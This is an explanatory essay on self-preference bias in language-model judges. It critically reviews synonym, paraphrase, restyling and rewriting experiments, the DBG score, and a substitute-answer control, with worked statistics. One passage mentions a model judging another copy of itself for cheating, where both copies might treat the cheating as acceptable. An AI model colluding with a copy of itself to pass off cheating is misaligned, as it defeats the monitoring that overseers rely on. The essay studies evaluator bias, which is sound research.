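Comparing a program's output before and after an edit is a stricter check on meaning. Mahbub and Feng took wrong solutions that two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, had written for short Python problems, and paired them with correct solutions by six other models. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, rewrote the judges' code in a different style. Mahbub and Feng discarded the roughly 2% of rewritten programs that gave different output. The rewriting did not change the comments, so any the judge had written stayed in its own words.

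Two judges and six rivals make twelve combinations. The judge's accuracy rose in eight of them and stayed the same in four. Llama-3.3-70B improved against five rivals, but Llama-3.1-70B improved against only three. Self-recognition changed less consistently, falling in seven combinations, staying the same in three and rising in two.

Judging by the percentages, many of these results seem to come from very few programs. Against Llama-3.2-1B, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 66.67% to 83.33%, which would be a rise from four to five correct verdicts out of six. The largest gain, from 22.73% to 54.55% against GPT-3.5, fits a rise from 5 to 12 out of 22. The largest groups seem to contain about 40 programs. Accuracy never fell, which is encouraging, but the size of any single gain is very uncertain.

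Mahbub and Feng don't describe any human or third-party check of the restyled programs, so some of the gain may come from new structures that made mistakes easier to see.

### Is recognition the reason?

Mahbub and Feng argue that rewording an answer makes the judge that wrote it less able to recognise it, so the judge stops favouring it. The results for the five original judges broadly fit this explanation, because recognition and harmful self-preference both fell. Mistral-Small's result fits poorly, because it gained the most of the four added judges even though it had little recognition to lose. It identified its own answers only 8.28% of the time before the edit.

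Its recognition score fell by 1.17 points while its accuracy rose by 6.74. Even if every lost recognition had changed a vote, that would explain only about a sixth of the gain. This calculation is approximate because the recognition score is an overall figure and may include cases where the judge's answer was right. The results for the other three judges don't support the account much better. Recognition fell by 1.1 points in Kimi-K2 and by 3.3 points in both GPT-OSS 20B and GLM-4.5-Air, while all three gained between 3.1 and 3.4 points in accuracy.

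Guessing between two answers would give a score of 50%, or 25% if the model has to be right in both orders, but Mistral-Small scored only 8%. It may usually have mistaken the rival's answer for its own. That seems unlikely if models claim the answers they prefer, because Mistral-Small preferred its own wrong answers 73% of the time. It may instead have kept choosing the answer in the same position, whichever model wrote it. The researchers don't explain how they counted such replies. If they counted them as failures, the low score is weak evidence about whether the model could recognise its own text.

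The preference for familiar text that Wataoka and colleagues found could have produced the same results even if the judge didn't recognise its own answers. Replacing a word the judge would have chosen often makes the answer less familiar to it, and so less likely to be preferred. The change would affect a third-party judge's preference less, because the original answer was not in the wording that judge favours. The third-party check can help rule out a loss of quality, but it can't distinguish a judge that recognises its own writing from one that only prefers familiar text.

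## Rewording the rival answer in the judge's words, and swapping explanations

Replacing two words leaves most of an answer's style in place. To remove the difference in style altogether, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival answer and left the judge's own answer unchanged. They expected self-recognition and harmful self-preference to fall further than they had after the synonym replacement, but both rose.

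The researchers concluded that once wording no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. That is probably true of many of the votes, but it doesn't explain why the judges chose their own wrong answers more often than before.

### What the judge reworded

This test used the same reading-comprehension questions as the synonym test, and the judge again had to say which answer was correct. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-4-Scout rewords an answer by Qwen2.5 after being told to keep the meaning.

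The two answers about the ship in "The Starbusters" show why rewording a rival answer is hard. One cited evidence from the story, and the other said only that the text mentions sighting alien stars. If the model that wrote the first is the judge and has to reword the second, it might write, "The ship was able to navigate by sighting alien stars, as the text indicates." This has the judge's form but still cites nothing from the story. Adding evidence would give the rival an argument it never made, but without it, a reader could still tell the two answers apart because only the judge's cites evidence.

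A model may also write differently when it rewords a text than when it answers a question. Mahbub and Feng don't report how closely the paraphrases resembled the judge's own answers, so some difference in style may have remained.

According to the paper's abstract, self-preference "recovers", which could mean that it returned to its level before any editing. The main text reports that harmful self-preference increased and that the judges became less accurate when their own answers were wrong. It doesn't give the size of either change, or a significance test like the one the researchers ran for the synonyms. The paper's opening chart shows the reversal for DeepSeek-V3, which chose its own wrong answers more often than the two Llama 4 judges did.

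### Why agreement alone can't raise the vote

A judge that attributes the ferry's delay to the weather had two possible reasons to pick its own answer before the paraphrase. It agreed with the explanation, and it may have favoured the formal wording. The paraphrase removes the wording as a reason, so the judge's preference should weaken, or stay the same if the wording never affected it.

In the additive model, the invented judge that gives style and agreement equal weight should go from 73% to 56%. Suppose an experiment finds 78% instead. The log-odds are then about 1.27 rather than 0.25, so something other than style must have added about 1.0. The five-point rise from 73% to 78% understates this addition, which also had to offset the expected fall.

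Even a return to exactly 73% would need explaining, because it would imply that style had no effect, whereas the synonym test suggested it had some.

### A weaker rival answer

The simplest explanation is that the paraphrase made the rival answer worse. The judge is rewording a claim it did not choose when it answered the question itself, and its version may express more doubt or drop a supporting detail. "The captain was waiting for the doctor" might become "the captain may have been waiting for the doctor".

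Any loss of quality greater than b would produce a rise, so a small loss is enough if style has little weight. The synonym results fit values of b from about 0.3 to 1.5. If similar values hold for the judges that paraphrased, the loss needed could be as small as 0.3, which a slightly careless paraphrase might cause, or as large as 1.5, which would take serious damage. A loss of 1.5 lowers an impartial judge's chance of picking the rival answer from 50% to 18%.

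Mahbub and Feng ran quality checks on the synonym replacements but report none of them for the judge's paraphrases. They print their prompts for answering, judging, replacing words and restyling code, but not the one for paraphrasing, so it is unclear whether the judge could see the passage while it paraphrased. If it could, it might have changed the rival's explanation to fit its own interpretation.

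Without such checks, both experiments fit the simple explanation that any edit makes an answer lose some votes. The edited answer lost votes both when the researchers edited the judge's answer and when the judge edited the rival answer. The third-party results are evidence against this explanation for the synonyms, but there is no comparable evidence against it for the paraphrases.

DeepSeek-V3's result makes clumsy wording a less likely explanation, because a strong model's paraphrase should usually read at least as well as the original. But a fluent paraphrase can still understate a claim.

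### A rival answer that lost its own good wording

The paraphrase may also have kept every claim but removed an advantage of the rival's wording. "The ferry left late because the captain was waiting for the doctor" is easier to read than the formal version, and many readers would prefer it, perhaps including a judge that writes formally. The rival answer would then lose votes when reworded in the judge's style, even if the paraphrase was accurate.

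Yang and colleagues found that some judges disfavour their own answers, but the synonym results suggest that the five judges here don't dislike their own style. If the rival's own wording helped its answer here, the more likely reason is that it was better written by anyone's standards. That would matter most when a small model rewords a larger one's answer, so the rise should be greatest in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This explanation fits DeepSeek-V3 less well.

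The reversal is also hard to explain with Wataoka and colleagues' proposal that judges prefer familiar text. A paraphrase in the judge's own words should be more familiar to the judge than the rival's original, so it should gain votes, but it lost them. Familiarity could still explain the result if an unexpected claim matters much more than unexpected wording, though a preference for familiar text would then be hard to distinguish from a preference for answers the judge agrees with.

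### More weight on claims

Mahbub and Feng write that shared belief "takes over" when style is gone. This can't happen in the additive model, because each factor's weight stays the same whatever else the answers contain. A judge that averages its reasons would behave differently. Suppose wording alone would add 0.5 to the log-odds of the judge choosing its own answer, claims alone would add 1.5, and the judge weights the two equally. With q at −0.5, the votes are as follows.

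| Pair shown to the judge | Log-odds of choosing own answer | Votes for own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited answers | −0.5 + (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Two words replaced in the judge's answer | −0.5 + (0.3 + 1.5)/2 = 0.4 | 60% |
| Rival answer in the judge's words | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0 | 73% |

In the last row the wording favours neither answer, so the judge decides by the claims alone, and the weaker reason no longer dilutes the stronger one. This reproduces both the small fall after the synonyms and the rise after the paraphrase. The rise depends on claims being the stronger reason. If wording and claims each added 1.0, the vote would only return to its starting value.

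Of the three explanations, this one is closest to what the researchers propose. It is also fairly plausible for a judge told to say which answer is correct. But it is easy to find numbers that fit after the fact, and the experiment doesn't test whether judges average anything.

Votes from other judges would help distinguish these explanations. If the paraphrase weakened the rival answer's argument or spoiled its wording, other judges should turn against that answer too. If the judge only gives more weight to claims when the wording matches its own, the other judges have no common reason to turn against the rival answer, since they have their own views on the question.

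Judges don't always favour their own content when the wording is equalised. The story selections in Chae and colleagues' experiment had no individual style, yet self-preference was not statistically significant after the researchers made their adjustments. They count this as evidence against the familiarity explanation too, because each judge's usual choices should have been the most familiar to it.

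Dropping the verdicts that change with the order of the answers could also have contributed to the rise, since matching wording may make two answers harder to tell apart. Say a judge gives 100 consistent verdicts, 60 for its own wrong answer and 40 for the rival's. If the paraphrase makes 15 of those 40 depend on the order, they are dropped, and the harmful rate rises from 60% to 71% (60 of 85) even though the number of consistent verdicts for the judge's own answer hasn't changed.

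### Claiming an answer when the judge has written both

The researchers take the rise in self-recognition as a sign that judges can identify their own answers by what the answers claim. But once the judge has reworded the rival answer, it has written both texts. Only its original answer counts as its own in the test, and the wording gives it little help in identifying that one. It can still score well by picking the answer it agrees with, since that is usually the one it gave before.

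Suppose a judge got 100 questions wrong and, if asked again, would agree with its own earlier answer on 75 and with the rival's on 25. If it answers "Which did you write?" by picking the answer it agrees with, it scores 75% on self-recognition and also votes for its own wrong answer 75% of the time. The two scores match even though the judge doesn't remember its answer or recognise its own style.

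St. Amand and colleagues found a similar habit in unedited texts. Differences in wording can interfere with it, for instance when a judge mistakes a formal rival answer for its own. Matching the wording reduces this error, so the recognition score can rise even though the judge is no better at recognising its own writing.

If a judge picks out its own answer because it agrees with the answer's claims, that would still count as self-recognition under the definition used by Panickssery and colleagues. They mean only that a model can distinguish its outputs from other texts, not that it has any notion of itself. In that sense Mahbub and Feng are right that recognition can rely on claims. But this kind of recognition can't explain the judge's vote, because agreement produces both the recognition and the vote.

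### Swapping the explanations

To test whether style or agreement matters more, Mahbub and Feng had each model write an explanation for the option the other had chosen. The judge then compared its original option, explained by the rival, with the rival's option, explained by the judge. In the ferry example, the plain writer would argue that the weather caused the delay, and the judge would argue in its formal style that the captain was waiting for the doctor. If the judge switched to the doctor answer, the researchers would conclude that familiar style had outweighed agreement.

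The three stronger judges (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-4-Scout) were more likely to pick the rival's correct option when they had explained it themselves. The two weaker judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, instead chose their own wrong option more often when the rival had explained it. The researchers conclude that stronger models recognise their own writing better and prefer it, even when it contradicts their earlier choice. They attribute the weaker judges' shift to shared belief.

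That last step is odd, because the swap changed neither the judge's option nor the judge's reason to agree with it. The swap did introduce the rival's explanation, and the weaker judges moved towards that explanation.

The results for all five judges could be explained if each judge moved towards the option with the better explanation. Each judge's rivals were the other four models. Two of DeepSeek-V3's rivals were much smaller models, so the swap often gave the rival's option a better explanation than it had before. Three of Llama-3.1-8B's rivals were stronger models, so the swap usually gave the better explanation to Llama's own original option.

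Swapping the explanations changes the arguments as well as the wording. When the judge was wrong, it now had to argue for the correct option while the rival argued for a wrong one. To defend the doctor answer, the judge would have to go back to the passage, which describes the captain looking up the road and casting off as soon as the doctor arrived. The passage contains much less evidence for the weather answer. A judge that changes its vote after reading the explanation for the doctor answer may be responding to good evidence that it missed the first time. However, a small model may not find that evidence, and a strong rival could make even the weather answer sound convincing.

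The researchers later tried to control for explanation quality by looking only at pairs in which both models were among the three stronger ones. The judges still moved towards the option they had explained, but by less than when weaker rivals were included. So quality probably accounts for part of the shift, and style may account for some of the rest. The control is rough because it treats the three models as equally good at explaining and doesn't rate the explanations themselves. It also doesn't remove the advantage of arguing for the correct option.

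In a further check, a weaker model explained the judge's original option, which was correct. Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, acting as judges, still chose that option more than half the time. The researchers interpret this as the judges keeping to their belief despite a poorer argument. But the judges may also have chosen the option because it was right and they could confirm it in the passage.

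The results of the paraphrase and the swap are hard to explain together. Giving both answers the judge's style raised the vote for the judge's claim, while giving that style only to the rival's claim lowered it among the stronger judges. With fixed weights, both edits should lower the vote, the second by twice as much. The averaging rule does better. With the same invented numbers, it gives the crossed pair −0.5 + (−0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0, or 50%, compared with 62% for the unedited answers. A poor paraphrase in one experiment and a good new explanation in the other would produce the same pattern. For the two weaker judges, neither rule explains the results unless the explanations differed in quality.

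### How much self-preference could anyone remove?

Mahbub and Feng conclude from these results that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely without separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. They think a more realistic aim is to stop judges from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

A judge tends to repeat its own mistakes, as people would if they marked their own exams without an answer key. A reader made this point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about the work of Panickssery and colleagues, and added that the same person in two sittings would show the effect too. The argument doesn't really depend on the paraphrasing result.

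Judges tend to repeat their own mistakes, but they can overcome this. When a judge votes, it has seen the rival's answer and reasons, which it hadn't when it wrote its own answer. Even before any editing, GLM-4.5-Air conceded to a correct rival answer more than twice as often as Mistral-Small did. GLM-4.5-Air may have revised its view, or its first answer may have been a slip, but nothing suggests that it conceded by ignoring its beliefs. An answer key or a program that the judge can run provides further evidence, which helps if the judge follows it even when it contradicts the judge's own view.

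It also matters which bias one hopes to remove. Suppose a judge gives the weather answer the same chance of winning whether the judge or another model wrote it. This judge will still choose the weather when it believes the weather was to blame, but it has no bias towards its own answers as such. The replacement test in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* checks for that bias, and removing it wouldn't require separating the judge's verdicts from its beliefs.

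Minimising harmful self-preference would be a poor goal. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was right in 66% of its comparisons. With only this figure to go on, a judge would do best by always picking its own answer. It would then be right 66% of the time, with a harmful rate of 100%. Always picking the rival's answer would reduce the harmful rate to zero, but accuracy would fall to 34%. Relying too heavily on a belief means giving it more weight than its record and the evidence justify, and the harmful rate alone doesn't measure that.

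The same problem affects judge paraphrasing, because Mahbub and Feng report its effect only for cases where the judge is wrong. If paraphrasing also makes a judge keep its own answer more often when it is right, a strong judge could become more accurate overall. If a judge's answers are right 66% of the time and it votes for itself five percentage points more often in both kinds of case, it would gain 3.3 points of accuracy from the cases where it is right and lose 1.7 from those where it is wrong.

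The researchers recommend that models not judge their own answers and that evaluators take a majority vote among several judges whose verdicts rarely change with the order of the answers. They report no experiment with such a panel. A panel would reduce the effect of any one judge's preference for its own style, but its members could still make the same mistake and vote against a correct answer. The researchers are also concerned about developers using a model to check another copy of itself for cheating. Rewording the copy's output before the check would help little if both copies treat the cheating as acceptable.

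## Rewriting both answers in one new style

Judge paraphrasing edits only the rival answer, so a careless edit hurts only that answer. *Beyond the Surface* describes a more even test, in which an outside model rewrote both answers in the same new style. Self-preference fell on average, whereas judge paraphrasing had raised it. The rewriting also brought most pairs of answers closer in quality, so it is less clear how much of the fall was due to style.

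### The DBG score

The researchers drew 500 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests to chatbots, and asked pairs of models for answers of no more than 200 words. These prompts have no answer key, so the researchers needed another measure of quality. They took the verdicts of a panel of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as gold judgments. The DBG score, named after the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is then:

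DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − panel's win rate for the same answers

The score compares different judges on the same answers, as does the rank bias that Ansari and colleagues use. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged each other's answers, Qwen picked its own 52.3% of the time and Llama picked its own 50.0%. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Llama's DBG score is therefore +4.5 points and Qwen's is −2.2, although Qwen picked its own answers slightly more often.

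The researchers derive the score from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that predicts who wins a comparison from the scores of the two sides. A judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus any bias towards it, and the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of picking one over the other. The researchers assume that a judge is biased only towards its own answer. In the notation of the simple vote model, the quality gap is q and the bias is b + c, the combined effect of style and agreement:

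Judge's chance of picking its own answer = σ(q + b + c)

Unbiased judge's chance of picking that answer = σ(q)

DBG score = average over all prompts of σ(q + b + c) − σ(q)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns log-odds back into a probability.

Subtracting the panel's win rate leaves the score partly dependent on answer quality. For a small bias, the score is roughly p × (1 − p) × (b + c), where p is the unbiased judge's chance of picking the answer. A bias of 0.2 adds about five points when the answers are equally good, but less than two when an unbiased judge would pick one of them 90% of the time.

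The votes are also less precise than the formula. A judge replies with the letter A or B, and the researchers average the probability of each answer's letter over both orders, then count the likelier answer as the winner. A judge that leans slightly towards its own answer on every prompt therefore gets the same win rate as one that is certain every time. The researchers say this approximation works well when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. It works worst on near-ties, where a bias has the most influence.

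### How good is the panel?

A panel's verdicts are a fair reference only if its members' biases are small or cancel out. The researchers checked four model pairs and found that any two members agreed 81% to 87% of the time, which they count as evidence of reliability. But models can agree because they share a preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions by GPT-4 and by people. The models picked GPT-4's text 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Adding more such models to a panel would not cancel that preference.

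The researchers also compared the panel with human annotators. In the preprint, the annotators read 100 pairs of answers by the 70B and 8B versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct and chose the more helpful answer in each pair. They preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, and the panel did so 66% of the time. The annotators and the panel agreed on 74% of the prompts, compared with about 54% if their verdicts had been unrelated. The published version adds two more model pairs, and the panel's win rates are again within three points of the annotators'.

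The win rates match better than the individual verdicts because most disagreements cancel out. The DBG score uses only win rates, so this is acceptable, but 100 prompts are too few to check the match precisely. With 26 disagreements, the difference between the panel's win rate and the annotators' has a margin of error of about ten points. Only one judge in the style experiment had a DBG score larger than that margin.

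### Attractive and humorous answers

For the style experiment, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers to each prompt in an "attractive" style and, separately, in a "humorous" one. In the ferry example, the humorous version of the judge's answer might be "The ferry took one look at the rain and stayed in bed", and the rival's might be "The captain wasn't going anywhere without his doctor". Both answers are now jokes, but they still give different causes for the delay.

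The researchers tested four pairs of models, each with a large and a small model from the same family. Two pairs were pre-trained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. The researchers gave these models two worked examples to help them judge. The other two pairs were the Instruct versions, which have had that further training.

The panel for this experiment excluded DeepSeek-V3, which would have been judging its own prose. Removing it changed the scores before any rewriting. Llama-3.1-70B's score on the same unedited answers rose from 0.4 to 3.3, a bigger change than the later fall to 1.4 in the attractive style. The published win rates contain half-votes, which suggests that a tied panel gave half a win to each side. Two judges probably tie more often than three, and extra ties would pull win rates towards 50%. This would explain why the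 panel's win rate for the larger model dropped in all four pairs.

The paper quotes only some of the DBG scores, but the others follow from the win rates in its chart.

| Judge | Original answers | Attractive | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.3 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | −3.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
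| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Average | 6.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Fourteen of the 16 scores fell after rewriting. Żatuchin writes that the common style cuts self-preference "by a third to a half". That is about right for the averages, which fell by 43% in the attractive style and 54% in the humorous one, but only two of the 16 individual scores fell by between a third and a half. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by about 60% in both styles, while its Instruct version's fell by only 3% and 12%. Three scores dropped below zero, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score nearly tripled in the attractive style.

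Many of these differences may be noise, and the paper gives no margins of error. If a judge and the panel disagree on one prompt in five, a DBG score based on 500 prompts has a margin of about four points either way. The margin for a change between two such scores is about 5.5 points if their errors are independent. Only three of the 16 changes are larger than that, and two of those are for Llama-3.1-8B.

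However, the overall fall doesn't depend on the panel. The panel's win rates for the two models in a pair always add up to 100%, so adding the two DBG scores cancels them out. The sum is the difference between how often the larger model votes for its own answers and how often the smaller model votes for those same answers. For the pre-trained Llama models, these figures were 72.5% and 50.5%, a gap of 22.0 points. The gap fell to 8.6 points in the attractive style and 5.6 in the humorous one. It fell in seven of the eight combinations of model pair and style, so the two judges' verdicts did move closer together.

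### Could a narrower quality gap explain the fall?

The rewriting seems to have reduced the differences in quality. When the panel judged the pre-trained Llama models, the larger model's win rate dropped from 69.2% to 57.4% in the attractive style and 58.8% in the humorous one. Both Instruct pairs showed a similar drop. DeepSeek-V3 may have improved the weaker answers, or the new style may have distracted the panel from the answers' faults.

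According to the formula in *Beyond the Surface*, this should not lower the DBG score. The panel chose Llama-3.1-8B's original answers 30.8% of the time (−0.81 in log-odds), and the model itself chose them 49.5% of the time (−0.02), which implies a bias of 0.79. After the attractive rewriting, the panel's figure rose to 42.6% (−0.30). With the same bias, the model would have chosen its own answers 62.0% of the time, and its score would have risen from 18.7 to 19.4. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same calculation predicts a rise from 3.3 to 3.9. These figures assume that every prompt has the same quality gap, but even without that assumption, a bias decides more votes when the answers are close.

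The formula assumes, though, that the judge responds to quality as strongly as the panel does. A weak judge may not. One more factor, k, allows for this:

Judge's log-odds of picking its own answer = k × q + b + c

When k is 1, this is the original model. When k is 0 and there is no bias, the judge chooses at random, so it picks its own answer half the time, however bad that answer is. Its DBG score is 50% minus the panel's win rate, so the score shrinks as the weaker answers improve. Llama-3.1-8B's results are very close to this pattern.

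| Version of the answers | Panel's win rate for Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B's own vote | DBG score | Score for a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 49.5% | 18.7 | 19.2 |
| Attractive | 42.6% | 49.8% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Humorous | 41.2% | 48.6% | 7.4 | 8.8 |

The model chose its own answer about as often after the rewriting as before. Its score had the largest fall in the experiment, but nearly all of that fall came from a change in the panel's verdicts. The model may therefore have been guessing, a problem that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* examines.

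Llama-3.1-8B probably did not always choose at random. In a comparison with Google's Gemma-2-9B, it picked its own answers 60.6% of the time, while the full panel picked them 45.7% of the time. A bias towards its own style could also explain the steady vote in the table, if the loss of that style happened to offset the improvement in its answers. A competence test like the one Yang and colleagues used would help decide between these explanations.

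Low sensitivity to quality raises the score of a small model, whose answers should usually lose, and lowers the score of a large one. A narrower quality gap weakens both effects, so it could lower the small judges' scores without lowering the large judges' scores. In the attractive style, the small judges' average fell from 10.1 to 4.4, while the large judges' average stayed at about 3. The humorous style gives better evidence that wording matters because the large judges' average also fell, from 2.9 to 0.4, though that is a small change for an experiment of this size.

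The small Instruct models are more informative than Llama-3.1-8B because their votes followed the panel's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose its own answers 39.7% of the time at first and 50.8% in the attractive style, and the panel's win rate rose by almost exactly the same amount. Its self-preference was nearly the same in all three versions, so style seems to have contributed little. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's self-preference fell by about a third.

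### Did the rewritten answers keep their meaning?

DeepSeek-V3 may have changed the claims in an answer along with its style, for example by correcting a mistake or dropping an unusual suggestion while adding jokes. To check for this, the researchers converted the original and rewritten versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and used t-SNE to plot them as points on a flat map. The two sets of points largely overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the rewriting had little effect on meaning.

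The map is weak evidence for that conclusion. It shows that the two sets of answers cover the same range of topics, which could be true even if many individual answers had changed. The map would look identical if the rewritten answers were shuffled among the prompts. A better check would compare each answer with its own rewrite, claim by claim. The researchers also mapped the answers of only one model, a strong one. DeepSeek-V3 had more to fix in the answers of the small pre-trained models, whose scores changed the most.

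Embeddings can also miss a changed claim, such as one recommendation replaced by another, just as they can miss differences in style.

### What remains after the rewriting

On average, the judges still picked their own answers three to four percentage points more often than the panel did. The researchers suggest that the answers' content may also contribute to self-preference. In the vote model, a perfect common rewrite removes b and leaves c, so the remaining gap would measure agreement. This holds only if the rewriting removes every trace of the original style and the panel measures quality correctly.

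Neither is certain. DeepSeek-V3 could change an answer's tone but keep its order, its level of detail or some of its phrases, and traces of authorship can survive rewriting. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges prefer familiar text, so a few surviving phrases might win some votes even if the judge didn't recognise them. The two new styles should also have given similar results if they only removed the old one. For Qwen2.5-72B, the remainder was 6.4 points in the attractive style and 1.0 in the humorous one, so either the noise is considerable or the new style has effects of its own.

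The remainder also includes the panel's errors. As in the study by Yang and colleagues, a judge can look biased simply because its standards differ from those of the reference models. A judge that responds weakly to quality can also get a positive score without being biased, as in the coin-toss example.

Even if the whole remainder were agreement, open-ended prompts could not show whether the judge was wrong to agree with itself. Suppose a user asks how best to reach an island. The judge's answer recommends the ferry for the view, and the rival's recommends the bus over the bridge because it runs in any weather. After both answers are rewritten as jokes, the judge still picks the ferry and the panel picks the bus. The DBG score counts this vote towards the judge's bias, but the panel only has a different preference, and some travellers would side with the judge. Without a correct answer,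 nobody can sort such votes into harmful and legitimate self-preference. The researchers also calculated DBG scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where one can often check which answer is true, but they ran the rewriting experiment only on AlpacaEval.

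## Comparing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers

Chen and colleagues tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 2 families on tasks with checkable answers. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4o. Most of the strong judges' votes for themselves were legitimate, both in mathematics and in the other tasks. For Qwen2.5-72B, the legitimate share was 84% on the multiple-choice questions and 85% in programming. For Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker model, it was 33% on the multiple-choice questions, 53% in programming and 52% in mathematics. Models that solved more of the tasks also judged them more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

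When strong judges were wrong, however, they tended to vote for their own answers more often than weak judges did. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. But Qwen2.5-72B's 86% harmful rate in mathematics is an unweighted average over the seven rivals. The rate was 100% against five of them and about 50% against the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A weak rival seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each 100% rate probably comes from very few problems, yet it counts as much in the average as the rate against GPT-4o.

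Another possible reason, besides overconfidence, is the difficulty of the problems. A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, and it may find other models' wrong solutions to them just as convincing as its own. To test this, one can show the judge the same question with another model's wrong answer in place of its own.

### Replacing the judge's answer

The researchers behind *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* made this comparison. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and the rival had got right, then looked for other models that had also got them wrong. One of those wrong answers, the substitute, replaced the judge's answer, while the rival answer stayed the same. For each question:

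Surplus = probability that the judge picks its own wrong answer − probability that it picks the substitute

If several models had got the question wrong, the researchers averaged over all their answers. They then averaged the surplus over questions and used a paired t-test to check whether it was above zero:

t = average surplus ÷ √(variance of the surplus ÷ number of cases)

In the ferry example, suppose the judge picks its own weather answer over the rival's doctor answer 70% of the time. Two other models also got the question wrong. One blamed the weather too, and the judge picks its answer 60% of the time. The other blamed the engine, and the judge picks that answer 30% of the time. The average for these two substitutes is 45%, so the surplus is 25 percentage points. A judge that only guessed would pick each wrong answer about half the time, so its surplus would be close to zero.

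The control averages the probabilities over both orders of the answers and keeps verdicts that change with the order. It therefore avoids the counting problem in the synonym and paraphrase experiments, where a judge's harmful rate could change just because some verdicts had become inconsistent.

### How much self-preference remained

The researchers applied the control to 37,448 pairs, using data or methods from four earlier studies. They concluded that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control and that about half of the original findings remained statistically significant.

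The programming results show why a raw harmful rate can mislead. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest rate of the 11 judges, picking its own wrong programs 50.1% of the time, but it picked other models' wrong programs about as often, so its surplus was −0.4 points. Qwen2.5-72B had the largest surplus, 10.3 points, although it picked its own wrong programs only 25.8% of the time.

A judge's rate against a particular rival can mislead in the same way. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong solutions over correct ones by Mistral-7B 99.6% of the time, but it also picked the substitutes 94.7% of the time. Against GPT-4o, it picked its own wrong solutions only 40.6% of the time and the substitutes 17.6%. The surplus was therefore about 5 points against Mistral-7B and 23 points against GPT-4o.

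The 10.4% figure can make a large bias look small because it expresses the surplus as a share of all votes for the judge's own wrong answers. Over all rivals in mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong solutions 54.1% of the time and the substitutes 34.1% of the time. The control reduced its self-preference by 63% by the researchers' measure, but a bias of 20 points is still large enough to distort a comparison between models.

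Negative surpluses also cancel positive ones in the average. The average reduction in mathematics was almost 99%, which the researchers describe as a near-total collapse of self-preference. The individual surpluses ranged from −5.1 to +20.0 points, and seven of the 11 were negative. "Self-preference is nearly zero on average" is a fair summary of these results, but it doesn't describe Qwen2.5-72B. (That judge's figure also comes from only 20 cases.)

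More self-preference remained on the multiple-choice questions, where seven of the 11 judges had a statistically significant surplus. The largest was 23.3 points, for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training may have led models to favour particular ways of persuading, which would be a form of the style explanation.

They also re-analysed data from the study that introduced the DBG score. For these open-ended prompts, an answer counted as "wrong" if the panel of models had ranked it below the rival's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had surpluses of 6.3 and 6.4 points when their rivals were the larger models of the same family, so guessing doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference in those two judges. The re-analysis did not include the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, whose votes in the rewriting experiment looked most like coin tosses.

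For news summaries, the surpluses were strongly negative. On one set of articles, GPT-4 picked its own losing summaries 49% of the time and the substitutes 67% of the time. The substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. A summary from one of these models could lose to the rival's and still be much better than GPT-4's. Because the control requires only that both answers lost, it matches summaries less closely than answers that are simply right or wrong.

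Chen and colleagues found that judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. In mathematics, this reduced the harmful rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 57% to 19%. In the re-analysis, that judge's rate barely changed, from 49.7% to 46.6%, and its surplus doubled from 9.4 to 18.9 points. On the multiple-choice questions, reasoning lowered the surplus of all five judges for which the researchers report it, although four of them picked their own wrong answers more often. The runs with reasoning include many more cases (148 rather than 29 for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics), so some of these changes may come from a different mix of questions.

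Most of these judges are now fairly old, but unadjusted self-preference varies just as much among newer ones. Chae and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 rated its own story selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on a seven-point scale, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated theirs 0.67 and 0.90 points lower.

### The reading-comprehension judges

The control is most relevant to paraphrasing on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions that Mahbub and Feng used. The researchers re-tested three of the five original judges. The substitutes' rates in this table are calculated from the published rates and surpluses.

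| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks a substitute | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
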